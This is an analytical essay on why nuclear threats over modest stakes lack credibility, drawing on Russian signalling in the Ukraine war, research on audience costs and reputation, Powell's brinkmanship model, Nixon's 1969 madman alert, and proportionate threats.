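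In *The Effectiveness of Russian Nuclear Signaling in the Ukraine War*, a RAND report from November, Reif (2026) writes that Russia's threats had three aims, which were to deter Western intervention, limit outside support for Ukraine, and compel Ukraine to capitulate. These aims involve demands of different sizes, so whether the threats "worked" should be judged separately for each.

#### Deterring intervention

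No Western government has sent its army to fight Russia in Ukraine. The research organisation CNA (2025) counts this as the part of Russia's coercion that succeeded. But in December 2021, before the invasion and Putin's warning, Biden had already ruled out sending American troops. Russia's arsenal surely mattered, but the United States would probably have avoided a direct war with the other large nuclear power even if Putin had said nothing.

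This threat was also easy to believe because it was meant to deter and it protected a large interest. A war with NATO would have endangered Russia's army and perhaps its government.

#### Limiting aid

The demand that the West stop arming Ukraine was smaller, at least for the West, and the evidence on whether threats helped achieve it is mixed. A RealClearDefense (2026) commentary argues that the threats worked, because Washington and European capitals held back support early in the war for fear of escalation. *Averting Acute Escalation in Russia's War Against Ukraine* finds that the threats had some success in constraining military aid. CNA stresses that they failed to stop it.

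The United States began sending HIMARS, a long-range rocket launcher, in the summer of 2022. It agreed to send tanks in January 2023, and the first American-made F-16 fighters reached Ukraine in 2024. Biden long refused to let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia, but allowed it in November 2024. Each step followed a debate about whether it would go too far, and Russia did not respond to any of them with nuclear weapons.

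Fear of nuclear war was one of several causes of delay. Western armies were short of some of these weapons, Ukrainian crews needed training, and governments had to consider budgets and voters. But officials said openly that they worried about escalation, and at least some of them probably meant it.

The delays in sending weapons to Ukraine fit the objection that even a tiny chance of disaster should be enough to deter. A Western government lost little by holding back one type of missile, since Ukrainians were the ones who went without it. But Russia's nuclear threat became less effective as Western governments learned from its reactions. They sent weapons in small steps and could check how Russia responded before taking the next one, and no single shipment was worth a nuclear war to Moscow.

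According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), most of the Russian signals were not explicit threats. They played on the fear that events might slip out of control. They did not require anyone to believe that Putin would deliberately start a nuclear war over a missile delivery, which may be why they had some effect.

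#### Compelling surrender

Ukraine did not capitulate, which makes this the clearest failure of the three. But it supports the argument about modest stakes less than it seems to, because Russia was demanding territory and control over Ukraine's future. Like the Iranian government in 2025 and 2026, Ukraine's leaders had reason to refuse such demands even if they thought a nuclear attack fairly likely.

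Russia's nuclear threats were also doubtful because a strike on scattered Ukrainian troops would have gained little ground, and fallout would have landed on people whom Putin claimed as Russians. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons*, judged that the threats had not brought the desired results and that this had frustrated Russia's leaders.

| Aim | What compliance cost the target | What Russia stood to lose | Outcome |
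|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Western armies out | Very little | A war with NATO | Armies stayed out, probably for other reasons as well |
| Limit Western aid | Little for the West, a great deal for Ukraine | Ground and soldiers in Ukraine | Delays, followed by deliveries |
| Make Ukraine surrender | Almost everything | The aims of the invasion | Refusal |

None of these is a clean case of threatening overwhelming force over modest stakes. The demand about aid comes closest if one considers each shipment separately, and there the threats gained time but did not get the demand met.

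#### The diplomatic reaction

Other governments objected almost at once. On 2 March 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, including China and India, for a resolution that criticised both the invasion and the decision to raise the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. The vote covered the whole war, so it does not show how many states cared about the nuclear part.

Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, follows the later, more specific objections through 2022. In June the members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit." In August, under pressure at a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia stressed that it would use nuclear weapons only if its existence was in danger. That autumn the leaders of China, India and Germany spoke publicly against any use of nuclear weapons. In November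 the G20, which includes Russia, declared their use or threat of use "inadmissible."

China and India probably mattered most, because they were still buying Russian oil and Russia could lose them as customers. Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions and had fewer left to threaten.

Podvig also thinks Russia's published doctrine made its nuclear threats less convincing. It allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only when "the very existence of the state" was in jeopardy. Russian officials suggested that Western aid had put the state's existence at risk, but few people found this convincing, because Russia could have ended the danger by withdrawing. In November 2024 Russia loosened the wording to cover a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Podvig doubts that this made a threat over the annexed regions more convincing, because most of the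 world does not recognise them as Russian.

Some evidence suggests that Moscow took notice of the reaction. On 27 October 2022 Putin denied that Russia had ever threatened to use nuclear weapons on its own initiative, and Perkovich notes that he and other officials several times mentioned the international condemnation that would follow nuclear use. Sergey Karaganov, a Russian analyst who wants nuclear strikes on a NATO country, conceded in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain itself to the non-Western states he calls the "World Majority." But leaders can easily issue public denials they don't mean, and the Russian front was also becoming steadier by late October, so it is hard to separate the effect of diplomacy from that of the war itself.

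Podvig's conclusion that the episode showed nuclear weapons to be "essentially unusable" goes further than the evidence. If the American estimate was anywhere near right, Russia might have used them after a worse defeat in 2022, despite every resolution. The backlash gave Russia more to lose by carrying out a threat, but nobody knows whether that would be enough to deter it if its forces collapsed.

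American officials tried to make that penalty as heavy as possible. According to Perkovich, the Biden administration avoided any hint that it might use nuclear weapons, even the stock phrase that all options were on the table, and instead called Russia irresponsible. If Washington had answered with nuclear threats of its own, China and India would have found it easier to treat the two sides alike.

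Russians may be growing more accepting of nuclear use. According to Re: Russia (2024), the share who would justify it rose between April 2023 and November 2024, and regular statements by officials such as Dmitry Medvedev are meant to make it seem normal at home.

Russia's stakes have also changed. CSIS, an American think tank, found in *The Long Shadow* that Moscow escalated its nuclear signalling when it was losing ground. Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia’s Nuclear Threats*, writes that many observers stopped believing the threats once the fears of 2022 had passed, but he thinks further Russian setbacks and Ukrainian attacks deep inside Russia, including on nuclear-capable bombers, have made them more credible again. In October 2026, Brookings judged in *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* that Putin still does not want a nuclear war and is trying to bully and coerce.

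## Audience costs and reputation

Retaliation, foreign reactions and the nuclear taboo make an excessive threat harder to believe by raising C, the loss from carrying it out. A threatener can try to offset this by raising B, the loss from backing down. The simplest way is to make the threat in public, so that a leader who does nothing suffers an audience cost, meaning a loss of standing with voters or powerful colleagues at home.

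### How a public threat raises the price of backing down

In the captured ship example, the threatener would lose 55 by launching a nuclear strike and only 10 by letting the matter drop. Suppose the president promises on television to strike unless the ship is returned. If the president would lose another 50 by breaking that promise, backing down now means losing 60, so the president would rather strike, although the ship is worth no more than before.

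*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) builds this idea into a model of a crisis. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or let the confrontation continue. The longer it continues in public, the more a leader loses by backing down. A leader who would hate a war has reason to give way early, while there is less to lose by doing so, so each side learns something about the other when it doesn't give way. If neither does, both may reach a point where they would lose more by retreating than by fighting.

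In the model, the target has two reasons to believe a public threat. The first is that the risk of embarrassment at home deters bluffing. Imagine 100 governments in the same sort of dispute, of which 10 would fight. If bluffing carried no penalty, all 100 would make the threat, and the target would put the chance of execution at 10%. If the risk of embarrassment scares off 75 of the 90 bluffers, only 25 governments make the threat, and the chance is 40%. The second reason is that making the threat can change what the threatener wants. If the audience cost is so large that the 15 remaining bluffers would also rather fight than retreat, all 25 would carry out the threat.

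Audience costs discourage bluffing, but this adds much less credibility when the threat is far too big for the dispute. Perhaps one government in 1,000 would actually start a nuclear war over a ship. If the other 999 would bluff and publicity deters five-sixths of them, about 167 bluffers remain, and the chance that a given threat is sincere rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. That could still be enough to frighten a target that would back down at a very small risk of war. But for the threat to be likely to be sincere, audience costs must also make governments that would otherwise be bluffing willing to carry it out.

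In principle, audience costs could make a threat over a modest stake credible. The value of a seized ship, for example, limits what a state would ordinarily lose by backing down after a refusal, but not how publicly a president can promise to get the ship back. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) points out the uncomfortable implication that democracies could bully other states by deliberately using belligerent speeches to commit themselves.

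Publicity also makes giving in to a threat more humiliating for the target. In the last example, publicity made the threat about six times more believable. If it also raised the target's loss from complying from 1 to 6, the critical risk would rise sixfold too, and the target would have no more reason to comply than before. Similarly, game theorists who extended Fearon's model found that a greater ability to generate audience costs can leave a threatening state worse off when the prize is small compared with the cost of attacking.

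### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

The first direct evidence came from Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked roughly 1,100 American adults to imagine that one country had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out. Others read that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the broken threat. About a third of the first group disapproved of the president, compared with about half of the second, a gap of about 16 percentage points. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

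When asked for their reasons, respondents mentioned the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence, as the theory predicts. But Snyder and Borghard doubt that the result carries over to real politics, because the survey draws attention to the broken promise in a way that news coverage may not.

The experiment also does not show whether voters punish leaders more for backing down or for going to war, an objection Trager and Vavreck (2011) raise in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*. If voters would punish a war more, a public threat does little to persuade a target that war is coming.

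This objection is strongest for nuclear weapons. In the ship example, the president's loss of 55 from the strike left out the reaction of voters at home. If their disapproval of using the bomb over a ship would add another 30, the loss from striking is 85, while the loss from backing down is still 60. Voters would punish the president for either choice, but striking is now the worse one, so the president backs down.

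In 2000, Scott Sagan warned that vague nuclear threats could trap a president, who would feel obliged to use the weapons if the threat failed. This prompted researchers to run an experiment on 1,001 Americans. In the scenario, American intelligence expected a North Korean chemical attack. Depending on the version, the president only announced this, added that all military options were on the table, or threatened to use the nuclear arsenal. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

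When the president responded conventionally, he lost approval if he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons, but not if he had made the vague threat. Among people who had read the vague threat, approval was lower when the president used nuclear weapons than when he didn't. Neither threat made people more likely to want a nuclear strike.

The public preferred the conventional response even though two thousand people had died in this scenario. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons over a small dispute could expect even less support. But because the president hit back in every version, the experiment probably understates how much support a president would lose by threatening annihilation and then doing nothing.

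Real leaders can also explain why they backed down. Snyder and Borghard describe an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when a president justified backing down from a threat by citing new information. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2019 that leaders could also reduce these costs by doing something milder than they had threatened, such as ordering air strikes or sanctions instead of a promised invasion. This gives the target of a strong state's nuclear threat another reason to expect conventional bombs instead.

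### Why leaders choose vague words

A leader can avoid most of the audience cost by keeping threats vague. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied threats in twentieth-century crises and found none that committed a government to something it was not already determined to do. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums almost always meant to fight anyway, and some wanted an excuse to. In other cases, leaders warned of "grave consequences" and left open the time, place and kind of response.

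In January 1991, President Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops set hundreds of oil wells on fire. Bush did not use nuclear weapons, and his approval ratings reached a record after the war. Nobody could accuse him of breaking his word, because he had never said what the price was. Trump's warning to Iran in April 2026 named no weapon either, so the White House could deny that it was a nuclear threat.

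Besides protecting themselves, leaders have good reasons to avoid committing themselves early in a crisis. They don't yet know how determined the other side is, and they make threats partly to find out. Snyder and Borghard argue that there would be far more unnecessary wars if leaders committed themselves before learning this. In their account, even a fairly clear threat leaves a government several ways out. It can say that the opponent's action was not the kind it had warned about, that a concession on something else has settled the matter, or that it will respond later.

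In one survey experiment, respondents found precise threats more credible than imprecise ones. A leader can abandon a vague nuclear threat with little penalty, so a target that understands this should give it little weight. A public promise also binds a leader much less firmly than a machine that fires automatically would.

### The search for audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard examined crises since 1945 in which democracies had publicly threatened authoritarian states, deliberately picking cases that should have been easy for Fearon's theory. Suez in 1956 was the clearest, because Britain and France issued an ultimatum and backed it with force. They then stopped without gaining control of the canal, and Snyder and Borghard count this as a case in which the public did not punish the leader who backed down. Anthony Eden did resign in January 1957, but he cited ill health, and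 voters re-elected his party in 1959.

In the Iran hostage crisis, by contrast, the public did punish the leader, but it is hard to say whether his threats were the reason. Americans who wanted the hostages home had reason to be angry with President Carter whether or not he had threatened anybody. Snyder and Borghard conclude that other explanations also fit the details of the Cuban missile crisis better than audience costs do, even though a democracy made a public threat and the Soviet Union gave way, as the theory would predict.

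The pattern they report matters a great deal for small disputes. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. When audience costs appeared, the public had wanted a hard line before the leader said anything. In 1898, for example, the British government seemed to trap itself by publishing its stern letters to France during a confrontation over Fashoda, on the upper Nile. But British newspapers and voters were already furious, and hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible.

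An excessive threat over a modest demand needs audience costs more than any other threat does, because the dispute itself gives the threatener little reason to fight. But a public that cares little about the dispute is also the least likely to mind if the threat is not carried out. The exception is a dispute that is materially small but insulting, such as the seizure of a crew. Voters may then demand action, but they would probably do so even without a threat, and most would be satisfied with less than a nuclear attack.

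The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to a similar view in *Audience Costs* (2012). He examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

Defenders of the theory reply that audience costs are hard to see in the historical record, because leaders who fear punishment for empty threats will make only the threats they expect to succeed. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this but say that it goes too far, since the theory requires leaders to take a real risk and some of them do get caught bluffing. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to estimate the unseen costs by fitting a model of repeated crises to the record of international disputes. They estimate that audience costs work as a commitment device and make opponents more likely to back down. This result depends on whether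 the model describes how governments actually behave, and the data cover disputes of all kinds, very few of which involve threats of catastrophe.

Audience costs also can't make a threat credible if the target doesn't notice them. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders rarely study whether a democratic leader would suffer for backing down, and that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is. But generals or party officials who can act together to remove an authoritarian leader can also punish an empty threat, and statistical evidence suggests that most autocracies generate audience costs about as well as democracies do.

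### Public opinion and nuclear credibility

Voters can affect a threat's credibility even if they don't care about broken promises, because a leader is freer to order a strike they support. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment on British members of parliament and on American and British government employees. Participants were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them when the public supported it. They also took another country's nuclear threats more seriously when that country's public supported a strike. So people close to government do consider whether a foreign public supports a strike, and in a small dispute that support is usually missing.

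Sukin and Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, reach a similar result from another experimental survey. Public opinion changed how people interpreted nuclear signals, especially signals from a democracy, and respondents put significant weight on the leader's psychology and ideology. Sukin and Seitz give the example of Jeremy Corbyn, who led the British opposition from 2015 to 2020 and said that as prime minister he would never authorise a nuclear strike. Under Corbyn, Britain's nuclear threats would have had very little credibility, even though its submarines would have been just as capable.

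Political division at home may weaken a country's credibility more generally. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, surveyed people in several countries about American politics and found that polarisation among the American public lowers foreign trust in the United States whichever party is in power. They mainly studied the promise to protect allies, which is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country over something minor.

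A threat can also work through the target's public. Wucherpfennig and colleagues surveyed Germans about Russia's nuclear threats and found that many considered them credible, and that those who did were less willing to send modern weapons to Ukraine. A threat can therefore make it politically easier for the target's leaders to give way, even if they think it is a bluff. This is more likely when the target would give up little by complying, as Germans would by holding back a shipment.

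Survey answers may not match what governments do in a crisis. Melanie Sisson's *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* (Brookings, 2026) instead examines whether some American nuclear strategies coincide with more nuclear crises than others. Any such pattern is hard to interpret, because presidents choose strategies partly in response to the dangers they face.

### Does a reputation for keeping threats help?

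Besides the audience costs its leader faces at home, a state can lose reputation abroad if other governments conclude from one retreat that it will retreat again. This loss is also part of B, and it can be large even when the dispute is small, as Dulles believed about Quemoy. But most of it does not depend on making a threat, because a state that ignores the seizure of its ship looks weak whether or not it threatened anyone first. Snyder and Borghard found plenty of evidence that publics care about national honour, but little that they care separately about empty threats.

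In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the threatener has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to its past behaviour. Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin in 1958, let the deadline pass, and issued another in 1961. By Press's account, American and British officials took him at least as seriously the second time, because Soviet nuclear forces had grown. Kennedy responded to the second ultimatum by calling up reservists and asking Congress for more than $3 billion.

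This does not quite contradict Downes and Glaser, who think the abandoned deadlines made Khrushchev look like a bluffer. An official could doubt that he would enforce a deadline and still fear that a clash over Berlin would escalate out of control.

Press's argument faces stronger objections. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that their enemies were "small worms" and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way the year before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that states which had backed down in one dispute were more likely to face another challenge later. They also note that a state's present interests are hard to observe and that its past behaviour is one of the few clues to them.

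More recent evidence is just as hard to assign to one side. Haynes (2026), in *Retrenchment Signaling and the Erosion of NATO Credibility under Trump 2.0*, tracked opinion for a year in the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Canada and Russia, and in the British and German parliaments. The credibility of American commitments to NATO fell dramatically, and a modest rise in the credibility of the other allies did not make up for it. The fall might reflect damage to America's reputation, but it might equally reflect people updating their view of what Washington currently wants, as Press would expect.

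In *Phantom Signaling*, Nelson (2026) argues strongly that reputation matters, because credibility depends on whether a government's past conduct has given others reason to predict what it will do. Nelson criticises American officials for citing secret intelligence about Russian missiles, possible Chinese nuclear tests and Iran's nuclear programme without showing enough evidence or saying what would follow. Adversaries then learn that the accusations carry no defined consequences.

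A nuclear threat over something small is hard to believe whether or not reputation affects credibility. If Press is right that it doesn't, the target will ignore what the threatener did in the past and see how little is at stake now. If reputation does matter, the target will consider a record of more than eighty years in which no state has used a nuclear weapon, including many disputes in which a nuclear power did not get what it asked for.

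A threatener could still argue that it must act to protect its reputation. Press observed that leaders who pay little attention to others' past behaviour still worry a great deal about their own reputation, and a target that knows this should take that worry seriously even if it is mistaken. But citing reputation openly may not help. In the experiment that found precise threats more credible, respondents believed a threat less when the leader justified it by reputation.

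### Goliath's curse

The target's reputation may matter most. Powerful states usually threaten much weaker ones, and these threats often fail. In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes this to the target's fear that giving in would make it look easy to push around. A threatener that understood this fear could overcome it by asking for less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that military strength makes this harder, because stronger threateners are more likely to misjudge how much compensation is needed.

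Suppose a weak neighbour could make at most one more small demand after a target gives in. By giving in, the target might then lose anything from 0 to 2 beyond the demand itself, and the neighbour does not know the exact amount. If the neighbour offers compensation worth 1, the offer is off by at most 1. A very strong neighbour could keep making demands, so the hidden loss might be anything from 0 to 20. An offer worth 10 would leave some targets 10 short, and they would refuse.

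In 1939 Stalin demanded Finnish land along the border and offered about twice as much land elsewhere in Karelia in exchange. The Finns feared that the border demands were only the beginning, and no amount of land could remove that fear. Their fear was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

A competing explanation is that strong states demand too much. Haun (2015) argues in *Coercion, Survival, and War* that some demands are so severe that conceding them would put the target's survival at risk. This fits Iran's refusal to surrender unconditionally better than Sechser's argument does but, unlike Sechser's, it cannot explain resistance to a demand for a ship and its crew.

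Asking for less is therefore not enough, because a strong state also has to persuade the target that it will stop there. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less so, and that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint to make its assurances believable. They found support for this in a nationally representative survey that asked Americans how they would respond to an imaginary dispute with China.

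A leader who builds a reputation for carrying out excessive threats may make them more believable, but also gives targets less reason to comply. A government that destroyed a city over one ship would convince its next target that its threats were real. It would also have shown that it would kill on an enormous scale over something minor, so the next target would have little reason to think that handing over a second ship would make it safe.

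## How states have tried to make excessive threats believable

Audience costs and reputation do little to make a threat believable when it is far too big for the dispute, so states and strategists have looked for other methods. A state can let a crisis grow so dangerous that war might start by accident, or encourage its opponents to think its leader is mad. It can also make a smaller threat, or let someone or something other than the leader decide whether to strike.

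### Brinkmanship

A sane leader will not start a nuclear war over a captured ship, but might accept a very small risk of one. Schelling built a theory of coercion on this difference, first setting it out in an internal RAND paper in 1959, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. He called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance." The tactic, known as brinkmanship, is to coerce an opponent by raising a shared risk of unintended war that neither side fully controls. A state might put its forces on alert or start a limited fight instead of promising to launch a nuclear attack.

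Schelling's example is two mountain climbers tied together. If one threatens to jump unless the other does as he says, the other won't believe him. But he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull them both down, and the other may give in to make him come back.

The method looks well suited to small demands, because the risk can be any size. If each side would lose 10,000 units of value in a nuclear war, a 0.1% risk of war is an expected loss of 10 units for each. In principle, a state could create just enough danger that its opponent would rather hand over a ship than run the risk.

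The threatener runs the same risk as the target, so the target can wait for the threatener to back down. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes the contest as an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The risk grows as the crisis goes on. The side willing to run more of it wins, but both sides run whatever risk has built up by the time the loser backs down.

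Suppose a state would gain w by winning, lose s by giving in and lose d in a nuclear war. Running a risk r of war to win is worthwhile if w(1 − r) − dr is at least −s. The largest risk worth running is therefore (w + s)/(w + d), which Powell calls the state's resolve. The table applies this formula to a dispute over a captured ship, using made-up numbers.

| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from winning (w) | 5 | 5 |
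| Loss from giving in (s) | 10 | 45 |
| Loss from nuclear war (d) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Resolve | 0.15% | 0.5% |

The threatener would quit once the risk of war reached 0.15%. If the target knows this, it only has to hold out until then. The threatener would have run the risk for nothing, so it does better to quit at the start. In Powell's model, a state that knows it is less resolute never escalates.

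The threatener in the table loses because it cares less about the dispute than the target does. This difference is common when a powerful state demands something small, because the target also fears humiliation and further demands. A target that cared less than the threatener would give in, but it would probably have done so without a nuclear crisis.

In this model, a crisis happens only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute one. A state's resolve is the highest risk it would accept in exchange for certain victory. In a real crisis, holding on a little longer only slightly improves its chance of winning, so it should stop well before the risk reaches its resolve. In an example Powell gives, each state sees even odds that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% ends up running a risk of only about 1.5%. A state with a resolve of 0.15% should therefore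 drop out very early, unless its opponent mistakes it for a much more determined one.

A state could raise its resolve by making war less terrible for itself, for instance by building missile defences. In the table, the threatener's defences would have to cut its losses in a war by about 70% just to match the target's resolve. Powell concludes that defences change little unless they are very good. They would probably also raise the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States in a confrontation with a determined opponent, because Washington would push harder.

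The arithmetic also assumes that governments can choose how much risk to run. If a government aims for a 0.1% risk but creates a 1% risk, its expected loss from war rises from 10 to 100. It could tolerate that in a dispute worth 1,500, but the ship is worth only 15, counting both what it would gain by winning and lose by giving in. Estimates of the danger in real crises can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a government with little at stake can hardly run the right amount of risk on purpose.

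Brinkmanship is even less suited to a target that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. Brinkmanship requires both sides to fear a war that neither has chosen, but here only the threatener has nuclear weapons. The threatener would have to loosen control over its own arsenal to create that danger.

The best evidence that leaders have used brinkmanship comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Powell cites Marc Trachtenberg's finding that leading American officials thought a nuclear war could begin without either side deciding on one. They accepted some risk of this and consciously used it to influence Moscow. But the stakes in that crisis were enormous. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept their presence. India fought to get the land back, and scholars who doubt the value of nuclear threats count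 this conflict, the Kargil War, as a failure of nuclear blackmail. India might have been the more resolute side, since Pakistan was trying to take something India already held.

### Feigned madness

A leader can try to make an excessive threat believable by seeming insane enough to carry it out. Ellsberg explored this in another 1959 lecture, *The Political Uses of Madness*. According to *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus 2019), he thought a blackmailer could be "convincingly mad" in two ways. The blackmailer could seem so unpredictable that the victim would see at least a 1% chance of his taking any given action. Or he could behave predictably but have strange preferences, such as not caring how much he would lose in a war.

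In theory, seeming crazy enough to attack is the most direct way to make a disproportionate threat believable. The larger threat in the earlier table had a critical risk of one in 10,000, so a 1% chance that the leader is crazy enough to attack is 100 times what the threatener needs. Ellsberg thought unpredictability was most useful against a target that would tolerate only a very small risk of war.

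Ellsberg later said he had meant this as a warning about America's enemies and had never thought it advisable for an American leader. But Richard Nixon liked the idea, though he apparently did not get it from Ellsberg. "I call it the Madman Theory, Bob," he told his aide H. R. Haldeman, explaining that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to stop the war. He expected their leader, Ho Chi Minh, to be in Paris begging for peace within two days.

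#### The secret alert of October 1969

About six months after taking office, Nixon wrote privately to Ho that without a breakthrough by 1 November he would have to turn to "measures of great consequence and force." Ho rebuffed him. Nixon then ordered a worldwide nuclear alert that began on 13 October and lasted more than two weeks. The air force stopped combat training flights, got more bombers ready to take off, and flew nuclear-armed B-52s in circles over the polar ice cap. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, explain that Nixon meant to show leaders in Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war. He hoped the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to settle.

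Downes and Glaser see two flaws in the plan. Nixon wanted the Soviets, but not the American public, to notice the alert, so he kept it very limited, which made it look like a bluff. Washington also didn't clearly connect the alert to any demand, so the Soviets had to guess its purpose and it was almost impossible for them to comply.

They had good reason to guess wrong. The Soviet Union was in a nuclear crisis with China, and the border talks it had demanded were about to open. Its leaders could have taken the alert as a warning that the United States might intervene in that dispute. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, apparently never considered this.

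The signal also changed as it passed through the American armed forces. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes commanders who fought the president's orders, ignored parts of them or carried them out in ways that suited their own organisations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, was not told what the alert was for. State Department historians later had full access to the secret records but still could not give a definitive account. Without those records, Soviet analysts had little chance of working out its purpose.

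Because the threat was secret, Nixon also faced no audience cost. He let the 1 November deadline pass without an attack, and voters could not punish him for abandoning a nuclear threat they had never heard about.

The alert was too clumsy to show much about what Soviet leaders would have done if they had thought Nixon was mad. But it does point to a difficulty with the method, which is that a leader has to seem out of control while making a precise demand and running an orderly military operation to back it up.

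#### Leaders whom opponents thought mad

McManus argues that the effect of seeming mad depends on whether the madness appears to have limits. If a leader seems fanatical about one issue but reasonable about everything else, opponents will believe his threats on that issue and can give way without expecting further demands. Threats from a leader who always seems eager for war are just as believable, but opponents expect him to attack eventually whatever they do, so they may prefer to fight him before he gets stronger. Impulsive leaders can also frighten opponents into giving way, provided that only defiance seems to provoke them. If they might attack whenever they are in a bad mood, opponents have little reason to comply.

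Her main example of limited madness is Hitler in 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. On 3 September Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, lamented that the fate of millions depended on one man who was "half mad." After meeting Hitler, he told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity. McManus concludes that British officials thought Hitler calculated rationally but wanted extreme things. They gave way partly because they believed, or at least hoped, that he was extreme only about uniting Germans. His occupation of Prague the following March ended that hope, and Britain promised to defend Poland soon afterwards.

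This distinction makes feigned madness much less useful for small demands. McManus counts the belief that winning on a minor issue is worth any sacrifice among the preferences extreme enough to look mad. People can imagine a leader who would risk everything for a lost province, because nations do sometimes care that much about territory, but it is hard to imagine one who is fanatical about a single ship and sensible about everything else. A leader who seems willing to destroy a city over the ship is more likely to look dangerous in general.

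A leader might instead convince the target that defiance itself enrages him. That is more plausible in a small dispute, because people do lose their tempers over small things. But in McManus's view, this kind of madness helps less, because the target cannot be sure that refusing will set the leader off, and some targets will take the chance.

The statistical evidence on the madman theory is discouraging. *Crazy Like a Fox?* was the first study to test the theory on a large number of cases, using news reports to measure how mad leaders seemed. McManus later found a coding error in the study and published new results, which still show little support for the theory (McManus 2020). Other states were more likely to start military disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness. When such leaders started disputes themselves, their opponents were more likely to respond with force.

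A leader's slight reputation for madness did make opponents less likely to respond with force when the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities. States that can threaten annihilation are usually much stronger than their targets, so few of them would benefit. North Korea might be an exception, because it has nuclear weapons but is far weaker than the United States in other ways.

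These results do not prove that seeming mad causes the trouble. Journalists may call a leader mad because he does alarming things, and those actions, rather than his reputation, may provoke other states. McManus controlled for the number of disputes each leader had recently started, which partly addresses this problem.

Other evidence is slightly more favorable to the theory. In psychological experiments on negotiation, people who showed anger or switched unpredictably between emotions won more concessions. But the people who conceded had no reason to fear for their lives afterward. In February 2019 Donald Trump noted that people had called his aggressive approach to North Korea "crazy" and credited it with bringing the country to the bargaining table. Talks were a modest demand, like the Soviet demand on China in 1969. North Korea did hold talks, but it had other reasons to want them, and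 it has continued to expand its arsenal.

### Threatening less

A state can make a small threat when it wants something small. If another country seizes one of its ships, it can threaten to seize one of that country's. Suppose the target would lose 5 and the threatener 1 if the threat were carried out, and the threatener would lose 10 by letting the matter drop. The target might be 90% sure that the threatener would go ahead, so the expected harm of refusing is 4.5. It would lose 1 by complying, so it complies. The larger threat in the earlier table had an expected harm of only 0.5.

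A proportionate threat is also more reassuring, because taking a ship in return for a ship has an obvious connection to the dispute, and complying is less humiliating. But the threatener can't demand much. If the target would lose 6 by complying, because it fears one more demand, it will refuse even if it is certain that the threatener will carry out the threat. A nuclear arsenal doesn't help in making such threats either, since any country with a few patrol boats can threaten to seize a ship.

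Even a reduced threat can be too big to be credible. After North Korea captured the *Pueblo*, the United States sent an aircraft carrier towards the Korean coast and called up thousands of reservists, but North Korea still refused to release the crew. A conventional attack would have been far milder than a nuclear one. But it could have restarted the Korean War while half a million American troops were fighting in Vietnam, and the North Koreans could reasonably doubt that the United States would risk that.

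Some Cold War strategists wanted to scale down nuclear threats in the same way. A state would destroy one thing its opponent valued, hold the rest of its weapons in reserve, and threaten to continue. Powell notes that this approach received much less attention than brinkmanship, although strategists meant both to solve the credibility problem.

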